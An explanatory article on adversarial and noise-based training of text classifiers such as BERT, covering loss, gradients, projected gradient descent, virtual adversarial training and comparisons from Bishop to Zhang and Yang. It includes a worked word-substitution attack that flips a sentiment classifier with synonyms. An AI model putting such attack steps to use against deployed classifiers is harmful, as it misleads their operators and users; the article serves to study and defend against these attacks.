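# Training text models with noise and adversarial perturbations in their embeddings and hidden states

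## Background: embeddings, perturbations and attacks on text classifiers

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which turn each word into a vector (a list of numbers) and then work only with vectors. Researchers usually train these networks on unaltered texts, but since at least the 1990s they have also trained neural networks on inputs they deliberately perturbed. In a text model, they can perturb the vectors directly. The network then learns from points in its representation space (the space of the vectors inside the model) that may not correspond to any sentence a person could type.

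People train text models with perturbations for two reasons. Some want better accuracy on ordinary text, hoping that a network trained on slightly shifted vectors will handle new sentences better. Others want resistance to attackers who reword a text until the classifier gets it wrong. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, note that some methods serve both purposes, which is one reason the two are easy to confuse.

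### From a sentence to class probabilities

A text classifier might sort reviews such as "the acting is superb" into two classes, positive and negative. One such classifier is BERT, a network Google released in 2018. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call it the most widely used bidirectional encoder, meaning a network that processes each word using the words on both sides of it.

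*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a network with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has its own vector, called an embedding, which is learned in training and holds 768 numbers in the smaller of the two original BERT models. The network first looks up the embeddings of the tokens in the review. To each one it adds a vector for the token's position in the text and another that marks which of two sentences the token belongs to (a single review counts as one). It also puts a special classification token in front of the whole sequence.

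The vectors then pass through 12 layers. In each layer, an operation called self-attention mixes some information from all the other tokens into each token's vector. Each layer outputs a sequence of hidden states, one per token. The embedding of "superb" is the same 768 numbers in every review, but its hidden state after a few layers depends on the surrounding words. "The acting is superb" and "the acting is hardly superb" therefore give different hidden states for "superb".

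To classify the review, BERT multiplies the last hidden state of the classification token by a small matrix of weights, which yields one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 2 for positive and 0 for negative become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Classifiers built this way are still in use alongside much larger chat models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a self-published practical guide, lists them first among five families of models for quick decisions.

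### Loss, gradient and the size of a change

The loss measures how wrong the model is on one example. For classifiers it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. If the review is labelled positive, the loss is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13. If it is labelled negative, the loss is −ln 0.12, or about 2.1. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over many examples.

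The gradient of the loss with respect to a vector gives the rate at which the loss changes when each number in the vector changes a little. Suppose the embedding of "superb" had only two numbers and the gradient with respect to them were (−0.3, 0.4). Raising the first number by 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.003, and raising the second by 0.01 would raise it by about 0.004. Ordinary training computes the gradient with respect to the weights and steps against it to lower the loss. An attacker can instead compute the gradient with respect to the embedding and step along it to raise the loss.

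A vector norm measures the length of a vector. The Euclidean norm of (3, 4) is 5, the square root of 9 + 16. Another common choice, the maximum norm, takes the largest entry, ignoring sign, and gives 4. A norm bound, usually written ε (epsilon), is the largest length that a perturbation may have. With a Euclidean bound of 0.1 and the gradient above, the most harmful small step is (−0.06, 0.08), which points along the gradient and raises the loss by about 0.05.

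A random step of the same length could raise or lower the loss by at most 0.05. In 768 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, so the step's typical effect is, to a first approximation, only 1/√768 (about 1/28) of the adversarial one. Training with random noise is therefore very different from training with adversarial perturbations of the same size.

Regularisation is any change to training intended to reduce error on new examples rather than on the training examples. One standard form adds a penalty for large weights. For example, if the loss is 0.13, the weights are (3, 4) and the penalty is 0.001 times their squared length, the total to minimise is 0.13 + 0.001 × 25 = 0.155. Adding noise to the inputs can have a similar effect.

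Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the sum, over all classes, of the first probability times the logarithm of the first divided by the second. If a model outputs (0.88, 0.12) for the clean review and (0.70, 0.30) for a perturbed version, the KL divergence is 0.88 × ln(0.88/0.70) + 0.12 × ln(0.12/0.30), or about 0.09. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical. Computing it requires no label, so training can penalize changes in the model's output under perturbation even when the correct class is unknown. If the first distribution puts all its weight on the correct class, KL divergence reduces to the ordinary loss.

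### What a trainer can disturb, and how

A trainer can perturb the text, the embeddings or the hidden states. In each case, the trainer can choose the perturbation without using the loss, typically at random, or choose it to increase the loss.

| What the trainer disturbs | Without looking at the loss | So as to raise the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The text | Plain data augmentation | Adversarial data augmentation |
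| The embeddings | Random noise on embeddings | Embedding-space adversarial training |
| The hidden states | Random noise on hidden states | Latent adversarial training |

Papers do not use these names consistently. Goyal and colleagues, for instance, use "adversarial training" both for adding altered texts to the training data and for perturbing vectors inside the network. Methods within one cell can also differ, for example in the distribution they draw the noise from. Zhang and Yang compared several types of noise on word embeddings in 2018.

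The two text cells are plain and adversarial data augmentation. In plain data augmentation, the trainer adds altered copies of training texts without selecting them for their ability to fool the model. For example, back-translation might turn "the acting is superb" into "the acting is excellent" by translating it into French and back. In adversarial data augmentation, the trainer attacks the model and adds the altered texts that fooled it to the training data, with their correct labels. Both methods could produce the same sentence, but they differ in whether the trainer used the model to choose it.

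### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

For the right-hand column there is a general formula, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out for image classifiers. Write θ for the weights, x for the input, y for the correct label, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss. The trainer looks for

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

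where the average runs over the training examples. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: given this model and this example, find the allowed perturbation that does most harm. The outer minimum is the trainer's: find weights for which even that harm is small. For images x is a grid of pixel values. In embedding-space adversarial training it is the sequence of embeddings, and in latent adversarial training δ goes into the hidden states at some layer while the remaining layers compute the loss.

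Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it. The cheapest approximation takes a single step along the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several, and on embeddings it goes like this:

1. Look up the embeddings of the sentence and add a small random δ. Some versions start from zero.
2. Run the network on the perturbed embeddings, compute the loss for the correct label, and compute the gradient of that loss with respect to δ. The weights stay fixed.
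3. Add to δ a short step along the gradient.
4. Measure δ. If it is longer than ε, shrink it back to length ε. With ε = 0.1, a δ of (−0.09, 0.12) has length 0.15 and shrinks to (−0.06, 0.08). This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then use the final δ to update the weights in the ordinary way.

Despite the word "descent", the search increases the loss by descending on its negative. Mądry and colleagues bound the maximum norm, so their version uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient. Under a Euclidean bound, one would normally divide the gradient by its length. With either bound, taking five steps slows training by adding five forward and backward passes through the network to every weight update.

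The bound on a perturbation can give a misleading idea of what a model trained on, because the starting magnitude and the number and size of the steps also limit the perturbation. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025), a benchmark of defences for text models, uses five steps with a step size of 0.03, a starting magnitude of 0.05 and a Euclidean bound of 1. If the software scales every gradient to length 1 before taking the step, the perturbation can never grow beyond 0.05 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.20, so the projection has no effect.

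If the inner maximum is small enough for a given example, no perturbation within the bound changes the model's answer. This guarantee requires the true maximum, but PGD returns only the worst perturbation it finds, and a worse one may exist.

### Attacks that change the words

Someone who wants a classifier to label a bad review as good can change the words of the review but not their embeddings directly. A word-substitution attack replaces words with near-synonyms until the classifier's prediction changes. *Subspace Defense* (2024) describes how TextFooler, a widely used example, first finds the words that matter most to the model's prediction and then replaces them with synonyms that fit the grammar.

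An attack on the film review might go as follows, with invented numbers. Deleting "superb" lowers the positive probability more than deleting any other word, so the attack starts there. Replacing it with "marvellous" lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.61. Next, replacing "acting" with "performance" lowers it to 0.44, so the classifier now labels the review negative. A human reader would notice no change of opinion. A trainer doing adversarial data augmentation would add "the performance is marvellous" to the training set, labelled positive.

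The search is difficult because text is discrete, so a word can't be moved slightly in the direction of a gradient. A review with ten replaceable words and five synonyms for each has 6¹⁰ versions, about 60 million. According to Wang and Lin, several methods look for perturbations in the embedding space instead because searching the text takes so much computation. However, a ball of radius ε around the embedding of "superb" may not contain the embeddings of its synonyms.

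Explaining what a defence is for requires a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, what they know, and how many attempts they get. Goyal and colleagues sort attacks by whether they alter characters, words or whole sentences, and by whether the attacker has the model's parameters (white-box) or can only submit inputs and see the outputs (black-box). A threat model for the film reviews might allow only synonym substitutions, show the attacker the class probabilities but not the weights, and permit 200 queries. PGD on embeddings corresponds to a different attacker, who has the weights and can feed any vector into the network. Only testing can show whether training against that attacker helps against one limited to synonyms.

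### Measuring accuracy and resistance

Suppose a model classifies 90 of the 100 reviews in a test set correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. An attacker tries to reword those 90, since the model already gets the other ten wrong, and finds rewordings that flip the model's answer on 54 of them. The model still gets 36 of the 100 reviews right, so its accuracy under attack is 36%. The attack success rate is 60%, because the attack succeeded on 54 of the 90 reviews it targeted.

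The attack success rate equals one minus the ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy, here 1 − 36/90 = 60%. The tables of Wang and Lin fit this convention, and *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) likewise divides the successes by the number of texts attempted. *TextDecepter* (2020) instead defines the success rate as accuracy before the attack minus accuracy after it, which would make it 54% for the same model and attack. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) reports 100 minus the success rate as "adversarial accuracy", which would be 40% here if only the 90 attacked reviews count, while accuracy under attack is 36%. Such differences can easily exceed the gap between two defences, so comparing papers requires checking how each defines its measures.

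The attack success rate can also make a less accurate model look more robust. Suppose a second model gets only 80 reviews right before the attack and 36 right after it. Its attack success rate is 44/80, or 55%, which is lower than the first model's 60%, even though it gets the same number of reviews right under attack and is worse on ordinary text.

Accuracy under attack depends on the attack and its budget. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* points out that a model scores higher when the attacker has fewer queries. Many papers, including *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025), therefore also report the average number of queries an attack needed. A score can also be misleadingly high because of gradient masking, in which the attack's search loses the signal that guides it although adversarial examples still exist. Wang and Lin describe a related case in which a model is so overconfident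 that its probabilities barely move when a word changes, so the attacker has nothing to guide the search. A different attack may still succeed in such cases.

Clean accuracy measures progress on the first of the two aims, and accuracy under attack measures progress on the second. An improvement in one does not show that the other has improved. If training with noise raises clean accuracy from 90% to 92%, the model classifies unaltered reviews better, but the attacker may still flip 54 reviews or more. If adversarial training raises accuracy under attack from 36% to 60%, clean accuracy may have risen, stayed the same or fallen, which can be determined only by testing the model on unaltered reviews.

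## 1995 to 2017: from random noise to adversarial perturbations of word embeddings

By the early 1990s, researchers had seen that adding random noise to a neural network's inputs during training could lower its error on new examples. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) explained this by showing that small noise has the same effect as a penalty on how strongly the model's output reacts to changes in its input. Twenty years later, researchers were moving word embeddings in the direction that most increased the loss, with much the same aim of lowering error on new examples.

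### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

The effect is easiest to see in a model with a single weight. Suppose the model predicts y as wx, and the trainer adds noise ξ to x, with mean zero and variance s. The average squared error over the noise is

average of (w(x + ξ) − y)² = (wx − y)² + s·w²

because the cross term 2(wx − y)wξ averages to zero and ξ² averages to s. The noise has added a penalty on large weights, with s setting its strength.

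Suppose x = y = 1. Without noise, the best weight is 1, which fits the example perfectly. With s = 0.25, training minimises (w − 1)² + 0.25w², which is smallest at w = 1/1.25 = 0.8. The squared error there is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.16, for a total of 0.20, compared with 0.25 at w = 1. The model fits the example slightly worse, but a change of 0.1 in x moves its prediction by 0.08 instead of 0.1.

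For a curved model, write f for its output, t for the target, and f′ and f″ for the first and second derivatives of f with respect to the input. If the noise is small, f(x + ξ) is approximately f + f′ξ + ½f″ξ². Putting this into the squared error and averaging over the noise gives

(f − t)² + s·(f′)² + s·(f − t)·f″

The middle term penalises steep slopes. The last term is awkward because it can be negative without limit, so nobody could safely minimise this expression directly. Bishop showed that it drops out. A flexible enough model has its lowest error when f equals the average target for each input. Small noise shifts that solution by an amount proportional to s, so f − t, averaged over the targets, is also proportional to s at the new minimum. The last term is then proportional to s², which is negligible when s is small. (Bishop's paper prints the last term with an extra factor of ½,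 which does no harm, since the term vanishes anyway.)

With many inputs, the penalty is s times the sum of the squared slopes for all inputs. Mathematicians call penalties built from squared derivatives Tikhonov regularisation, hence the paper's title. A trainer can add this penalty directly to the loss instead of adding noise.

With the log-probability loss that classifiers use, Bishop's penalty for a two-class model with output probability f is proportional to (f′)²/(f(1 − f)). If f is the logistic function of a score a, this simplifies to f(1 − f)(a′)². The factor f(1 − f) is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, 0.11 at 0.88, and 0.01 at 0.99, so random noise mainly smooths a classifier near inputs where its output probability is close to 0.5.

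Bishop's equivalence assumes a large data set and a model flexible enough to reach the average target. Leen, in *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning*, adds that it describes only the best weights, and that training may take a different route to them. The equivalence also becomes inaccurate when the noise is large. The one-weight formula above is exact at any noise level because a straight line has no curvature. For f = wx² at x = 1 with Gaussian noise, however, the average error contains both 6sw² and 3s²w², and the small-noise approximation leaves out the second term. The missing term is 0.5% as large as 6sw² at s = 0.01 and half as large at s = 1.

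Leen also extended the argument from noise to other distortions that leave the label unchanged, such as slightly rotating an image. Training on distorted copies penalises changes in the output when the input moves in the direction of the distortion. Data augmentation works the same way, although replacing a word is not really a small change in Leen's sense.

### Dropout

Dropout is the most common form of noise in training text models. During training, it sets each input or hidden unit to zero with probability p and usually multiplies the remaining units by 1/(1 − p), so that each unit's average stays the same. With this scaling, the noise is multiplicative, because dropout multiplies each unit by a random number with mean 1 and variance p/(1 − p).

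In the one-weight example, this adds w²x²·p/(1 − p) to the squared error. A dropout rate of 0.2 gives p/(1 − p) = 0.25, and with x = y = 1 the best weight is again 0.8. The penalty now grows with x², so dropout penalises a weight more when its input tends to be large. The analysis is harder in deeper networks. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) describes later work that splits dropout's effect into an explicit penalty and an implicit part.

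### A single step along the gradient

Random noise does not depend on what the model is sensitive to. Earlier work had found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image could make a network misclassify it, but finding each change required a search that took a lot of computation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a way to find such changes with little computation.

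Their shortcut treats the loss as a straight line near the input. With g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

where g·δ is the sum of the products of matching entries. It equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. Under a Euclidean bound ε, the best an attacker can do is make the angle zero and use the full length, so δ = εg/‖g‖, which raises the loss by about ε‖g‖.

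Under a maximum-norm bound, the attacker can choose each entry separately and should move each by ε in the direction of its gradient. This gives δ = ε·sign(g), which Goodfellow and colleagues named the fast gradient sign method. For the gradient (−0.3, 0.4) from the background section and a bound of 0.1, the step is (−0.1, 0.1). It raises the loss by about 0.07, compared with 0.05 under the Euclidean bound.

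Either step needs only one gradient computation. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the sign version on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, allowing each pixel to change by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A maxout network, which is built from piecewise linear units, misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images. When they trained a larger maxout network on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images, the error rate on perturbed images fell to 17.9%. Adversarial training also reduced the original network's error on clean images from 0.94% to 0.84%, and the larger network reached an average of 0.78%.

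They also trained networks on random noise of the same maximum size, which gave essentially no protection against an attacker who follows the gradient. Networks trained with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from every pixel still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial images, and networks trained with uniform noise between those limits misclassified 90.4%.

The straight-line approximation is less accurate than these results might suggest. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes adversarial examples to networks behaving too linearly, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significantly more non-linearity along the single-step direction than along random ones. A single step can still point towards higher loss when the approximation gives a poor estimate of the increase, which is one reason to take several smaller steps, as PGD does.

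### Why random noise of the same length does less

As explained in the background section, a random step in d dimensions typically changes the loss by only about 1/√d as much as an adversarial step of the same length, because only the component along the gradient matters to first order. The squared entries of a random vector of length 1 add up to 1, and all directions are equally likely, so its squared component along the gradient averages 1/d.

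For text, d is the total number of values in the input's embeddings. The IMDB film reviews that Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow used in 2016 average 239 words, and each word's embedding had 256 dimensions. An average review therefore has 239 × 256 = 61,184 dimensions, and the square root of that is about 247. A random perturbation of such a review typically has a first-order effect about 247 times smaller than that of an adversarial perturbation of the same length.

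The first-order effect of random noise on the loss averages out over many draws, leaving the second-order effect that Bishop turned into a penalty. An adversarial perturbation keeps its first-order effect because the trainer always chooses the sign that increases the loss.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a similar result about how large a perturbation must be to change a classifier's answer. For a linear classifier, random noise typically has to be on the order of √d times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation. The result extends to non-linear classifiers if the boundary between the classes is close enough to flat.

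They also considered an attacker who can search freely, but only within a random subspace of m dimensions. The factor then falls to √(d/m), so an attacker with 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the shortest one. A model that is very robust to random noise may therefore still be easy to attack, even for someone with limited control over its input.

### Virtual adversarial training

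The single-step method needs the correct label to compute the loss. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, removed that requirement. Instead of looking for the perturbation that most reduces the probability of the correct class, virtual adversarial training looks for the one that most changes the model's own prediction, measured by KL divergence:

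max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of KL( p(· | x), p(· | x + δ) )

Here p(· | x) is the model's distribution over the classes for input x. Training adds the resulting divergence to the ordinary loss. The model's current prediction acts as a "virtual" label, so the method can use unlabelled texts or images.

The straight-line approximation fails here. At δ = 0 the two predictions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. Finding a direction therefore requires the second-order approximation ½δᵀHδ, where the matrix H describes how fast the divergence curves upwards in each direction. The most harmful δ points along the direction of greatest curvature, which is the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue.

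Computing H would be far too expensive, so the method uses power iteration. This starts from a random direction and repeatedly multiplies it by H, which stretches the component along the greatest curvature more than the others. If H multiplies the first coordinate by 9 and the second by 1, the starting direction (0.6, 0.8) becomes (5.4, 0.8). One multiplication has reduced its angle to the best direction from 53 degrees to about 8. In practice, each update works like this:

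1. Draw a very small random vector and add it to the input.
2. Compute the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions.
3. Take the gradient of the divergence with respect to the small vector, which is approximately proportional to H times that vector.
4. Scale the gradient to length ε, use it as the perturbation, and train the model to reduce the divergence it causes.

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues found that one iteration was enough, so each update needs at most three forward and backward passes. For linear regression, the penalty is proportional to ε² times the squared length of the weight vector, the same form as s·w² in the one-weight example.

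Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, point out that, to second order, the virtual adversarial penalty depends on the largest eigenvalue of H, while random perturbations penalise the sum of all the eigenvalues. For perturbations of equal length, that sum is divided by d, because the noise spreads over every direction. A two-class model's prediction depends on a single score, so H has only one nonzero eigenvalue, and for small perturbations the random penalty is d times weaker.

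Experiments on images showed a smaller gap. On MNIST, their baseline had a test error of 1.11%, which fell to 0.84% with random perturbations and to 0.64% with virtual adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the corresponding errors were 6.67%, 6.30% and 5.81%. Random noise improved clean accuracy by roughly half as much as virtual adversarial perturbations did, even though similar noise had given almost no protection against attacks in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments. The two methods could use different perturbation sizes, so these results do not contradict the equal-length argument.

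Virtual adversarial training had a much larger advantage when labels were scarce. With 100 labelled MNIST images and the rest unlabelled, the error was 6.81% with random perturbations and 1.36% with virtual adversarial ones. Miyato and colleagues also tested whether random noise did worse only because it made the training updates more erratic. They averaged nine random perturbations per update and tuned the strength of the penalty, but random noise still did worse.

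### Adversarial perturbations of word embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, applied both methods to text by perturbing word embeddings. They treated all the embeddings of a text as one vector and set a single limit on the Euclidean norm of its perturbation, so the perturbation can fall mostly on the words that most affect the prediction.

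Their classifier was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running memory of it. They first trained it as a language model on labelled and unlabelled texts, then trained it to classify.

Unlike pixels, embeddings are learned, so a model can weaken a perturbation of fixed length by making its embeddings larger. If it multiplied every embedding by 100 and divided the weights that read them by 100, its predictions on real texts would stay the same, but a perturbation of length ε would be 100 times smaller relative to the embeddings. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen networks respond in this way to perturbations of their hidden layers, by making the hidden units' activations very large.

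To prevent this, Miyato and colleagues normalised the embeddings. They subtracted the average embedding from each one and divided by the standard deviation, weighting both by how often each word occurs in the training texts. Rescaling all the embeddings then has no effect. Normalisation alone did not improve accuracy. The baseline error on IMDB was 7.33% without it and 7.39% with it.

The adversarial loss is the average of −log p(y | s + δ) over the labelled texts, where s is the sequence of normalised embeddings and δ is the single Euclidean step described above. This is added to the ordinary loss on the clean text. The virtual adversarial loss is the average KL divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions, over both labelled and unlabelled texts. In each case, δ is treated as fixed when the weights are updated. The researchers tuned ε and the dropout rate on held-out texts.

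The paper reports test error on five datasets. Apart from the last column, which combines the two losses, each method uses one of them.

| Dataset | Labelled training texts | Average words | Baseline | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 239 | 7.39% | 6.21% | 5.91% | 6.09% |
| Elec (reviews of electronics) | 24,792 | 110 | 6.24% | 5.61% | 5.54% | 5.40% |
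| RCV1 (news topics) | 15,564 | 153 | 7.40% | 7.12% | 7.05% | 6.97% |
| DBpedia (categories of Wikipedia pages) | 560,000 | 49 | 0.90% | 0.79% | 0.76% | not reported |
| Rotten Tomatoes (snippets of film reviews) | 9,596 | 20 | 17.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% | 16.6% |

On IMDB, virtual adversarial training cut the error rate by a fifth, from 7.39% to 5.91%, or about 370 fewer mistakes on the 25,000 test reviews. The best earlier result the paper lists was 5.94%, from a more complex model. Only the virtual adversarial loss could use IMDB's 50,000 unlabelled reviews at this stage.

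Virtual adversarial training raised the error on Rotten Tomatoes from 17.9% to 19.1%. That dataset has few labelled snippets, all of them short, and the experiment added about 7.9 million unlabelled Amazon reviews. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the loss on unlabelled texts outweighed the loss on labelled ones, so the model learned to make stable predictions at the expense of accuracy. Adding the adversarial loss, which does use the labels, lowered the error to 16.6%.

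#### The random-noise controls

Miyato and colleagues also tried Gaussian noise in place of the adversarial perturbations. A fair comparison has to account for whether each method uses unlabelled texts, because these can help by themselves.

| Texts used on IMDB | Random perturbation | Adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled only | 7.20% | 6.21% |
| Labelled and unlabelled | 6.78% | 5.91% |

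Adversarial perturbations gave lower error rates than random noise in both comparisons, by nearly a percentage point. They also did better on DBpedia, where the error rate was 0.85% with random noise, 0.79% with adversarial training and 0.76% with virtual adversarial training. On IMDB with labelled texts only, the 0.19-point gain from noise could be chance, because an error rate near 7% on 25,000 texts has a sampling error of about 0.16 points. With unlabelled texts, noise reduced the error rate by 0.61 points, about 40% of the improvement from virtual adversarial training.

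That is more than one would expect if random noise were 247 times weaker. However, the random noise and the adversarial perturbation may not have been the same size. The paper describes the noise as Gaussian "with scaled norm, on each embedding in the sequence". If each word's noise had length ε, the noise on an average review of 239 words would be about 15 times as long as the adversarial perturbation, because the total length grows with the square root of the number of words. The controls show that adversarial perturbations worked better in this set-up, but not how much better they work at a given length. In later experiments on BERT-type models, random noise sometimes matched them.

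#### What happened to "good" and "bad"

The training also changed the embeddings. Miyato and colleagues ranked words by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two embeddings, not their lengths. In the baseline model, "bad" was the third nearest neighbour of "good". The two adjectives appear in front of the same nouns, so pre-training as a language model had placed their embeddings close together. Random noise moved "bad" only to sixth place, while adversarial training moved it to 19th and virtual adversarial training to 21st. The distance between the words rose from 0.361 in the baseline to 0.377 with random noise, and to 0.463 and 0.464 with the two adversarial methods.

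"Good" was the fourth nearest neighbour of "bad" in the baseline and with random noise, but fell to 36th with either adversarial method. If two words with opposite meanings have nearby embeddings, a small step from one towards the other can reverse the sentiment of a review. Adversarial training searches for such steps and penalises them, which creates pressure to move the embeddings apart. Random noise seldom points from "good" towards "bad", so it adds little of this pressure.

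#### Not a defence against attackers

These are all improvements in clean accuracy. The paper proposes the method exclusively as regularisation and states that it is "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because a perturbed embedding does not correspond to any word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer.

The first reason has held up better than the second. Anyone can read the embeddings of an open model, but a classifier that someone else runs still accepts only text. In contrast, an attacker can often submit perturbed pixels directly to an image classifier.

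These perturbations appear to be much smaller than the usual change in embedding when one word replaces another. The paper compared methods at a common value of ε = 5. Spread evenly over 239 words, that moves each embedding by about 0.32, while a normalised embedding with 256 entries has a typical length of about 16. A perturbation concentrated on a few words could move them further, but usually still much less than replacing them would. The paper did not test the method against word-substitution attacks.

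### Noise in the text itself

Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2017), in *Robust Training under Linguistic Adversity*, started from the same worry about embeddings and went the other way. They found that adversarial noise of only 1% on the embeddings could reduce a sentiment classifier to the level of random guessing. But embeddings are not how people write, so they trained on altered sentences instead, using four kinds of alteration:

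- A grammar-based parser and generator reordered the sentence, turning "The cat sat on the mat" into "On the mat sat the cat".
- A compression model deleted less important parts of the sentence.
- A WordNet method replaced words with near-synonyms from that lexical database.
- Another substitution method chose near-synonyms using embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

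The program made new random alterations each time it gave the classifier a sentence. It never checked whether an alteration caused the classifier to make an error, so despite the title, this is plain rather than adversarial data augmentation.

Choosing one of the four methods at random for each sentence gave the best accuracy on all four datasets. Accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.4% on film-review snippets, from 82.6% to 84.3% on customer reviews, from 92.4% to 93.6% on classifying sentences as subjective or objective, and from 84.5% to 84.8% on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Word dropout, which deletes words at random, gave no consistent improvement.

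Li and colleagues tested robustness without an attacker, by training on one kind of review and testing on another. The combined method raised accuracy from 67.0% to 68.4% in one direction and from 67.2% to 67.4% in the other. Altering the text can also change what a sentence means if a substitution is bad, a risk that small embedding perturbations largely avoid. At its highest noise level, the method based on adjusted embeddings reduced accuracy on film-review snippets to 76.2%, well below the baseline.

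The changes in the embeddings resemble those that Miyato and colleagues found. In the baseline customer-review classifier, the nearest neighbour of "superior" was "inferior". After training with WordNet substitutions, its three nearest neighbours were "exceptional", "excellent" and "unmatched". Random word substitutions can therefore also separate opposites, if the replacements are chosen by meaning.

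The two papers share one dataset, the film-review snippets that Miyato and colleagues call Rotten Tomatoes. Adversarial training on embeddings reduced the error on it by 1.1 percentage points, and the combined linguistic noise reduced it by 1.0. The methods can't be ranked from these results because the classifiers and baselines differed, but altering sentences was at least competitive with perturbing embeddings on ordinary text.

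## 2018: Zhang and Yang's comparison of noise types

By 2017, researchers had tried random noise, dropout and adversarial steps on word embeddings, but mostly in separate papers with different classifiers, so it was hard to tell which worked best. In *Word Embedding Perturbation for Sentence Classification*, Zhang and Yang (2018) compared seven kinds of perturbation on the same classifiers and datasets. The paper is a technical report from a course project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

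Zhang and Yang wanted to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples closely but does worse on new ones. Small datasets make this more likely. They considered altering the text, but expected that without very good rewriting tools this would produce sentences with the wrong labels. They measured only clean accuracy and never attacked the classifiers, though they write that some constraints on the noise "may improve models' robustness".

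### The seven perturbations

Six of the seven methods multiply the embeddings by noise. The network receives X ⊙ e instead of X, where X is the matrix of a sentence's embeddings, with one row per word, e is a noise matrix of the same shape, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The embeddings are unchanged if every entry of e is 1.

Gaussian noise draws each multiplier from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ:

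X ← X ⊙ e, with e ~ N(1, σ²)

Bernoulli noise is ordinary dropout on the embeddings, except that p is now the probability of keeping a number (a multiplier of 1) instead of dropping it (a multiplier of 0):

X ← (1/p) · X ⊙ e, with e ~ Bernoulli(p)

Semantic dropout draws one multiplier per dimension and uses it for every word, so a dropped dimension disappears from the whole sentence:

Xᵢⱼ ← (1/p) · Xᵢⱼ · eⱼ, with eⱼ ~ Bernoulli(p)

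The name reflects an assumption that different dimensions hold different aspects of meaning, which Zhang and Yang did not test.

Word dropout works on the list of word numbers, v, before the network looks up any embeddings:

v ← v ⊙ e, with one Bernoulli(p) multiplier per word

Number 0 stands for UNK, a placeholder for unknown words, so a dropped word gets the embedding of UNK. The other words keep their embeddings without rescaling. Since this changes the text, it is a form of ordinary data augmentation.

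Adversarial training starts with every multiplier at 1 and takes a single step in the direction that most increases the loss L:

e ← e + σ · g/‖g‖, where g is the gradient of L with respect to e

This resembles Miyato and colleagues' step, but it changes the multipliers instead of adding to the embeddings. Gaussian adversarial noise takes the same step from a random Gaussian e, much like one step of PGD from a random start without the projection.

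Bernoulli adversarial noise starts from a random dropout mask and then changes some of its entries:

1. Sort the entries of g by absolute value, starting with the smallest.
2. Go through them in that order. Where g is negative and the mask is 1, change the mask to 0. Where g is positive and the mask is 0, change it to 1. To first order, either change increases the loss.
3. Stop when the number of changes exceeds l × n × (1 − p), where l is the number of words and n is the size of an embedding.
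4. Multiply the embeddings by the mask and divide by p.

#### An example with two words

Suppose the sentence is "superb acting", with embeddings (2, −1, 0) and (1, 0.5, −2). Let the gradients of the loss with respect to these embeddings be (−0.35, −0.3, 0.9) and (−0.5, 0.8, 0.05). By the chain rule, each entry of g is the embedding entry times its gradient, so g is (−0.7, 0.3, 0) and (−0.5, 0.4, −0.1), with a total length of 1. The table uses σ = 0.1 and p = 0.8. For simplicity, it uses the same g for all three adversarial methods, although the starting noise would change g somewhat.

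| Perturbation | Random draw in this example | "superb" | "acting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | (2, −1, 0) | (1, 0.5, −2) |
| Gaussian | multipliers (1.1, 0.9, 1.05) and (0.95, 1, 1.1) | (2.2, −0.9, 0) | (0.95, 0.5, −2.2) |
| Bernoulli | drops the second number of "superb" | (2.5, 0, 0) | (1.25, 0.625, −2.5) |
| Adversarial | none | (1.86, −1.03, 0) | (0.95, 0.52, −1.98) |
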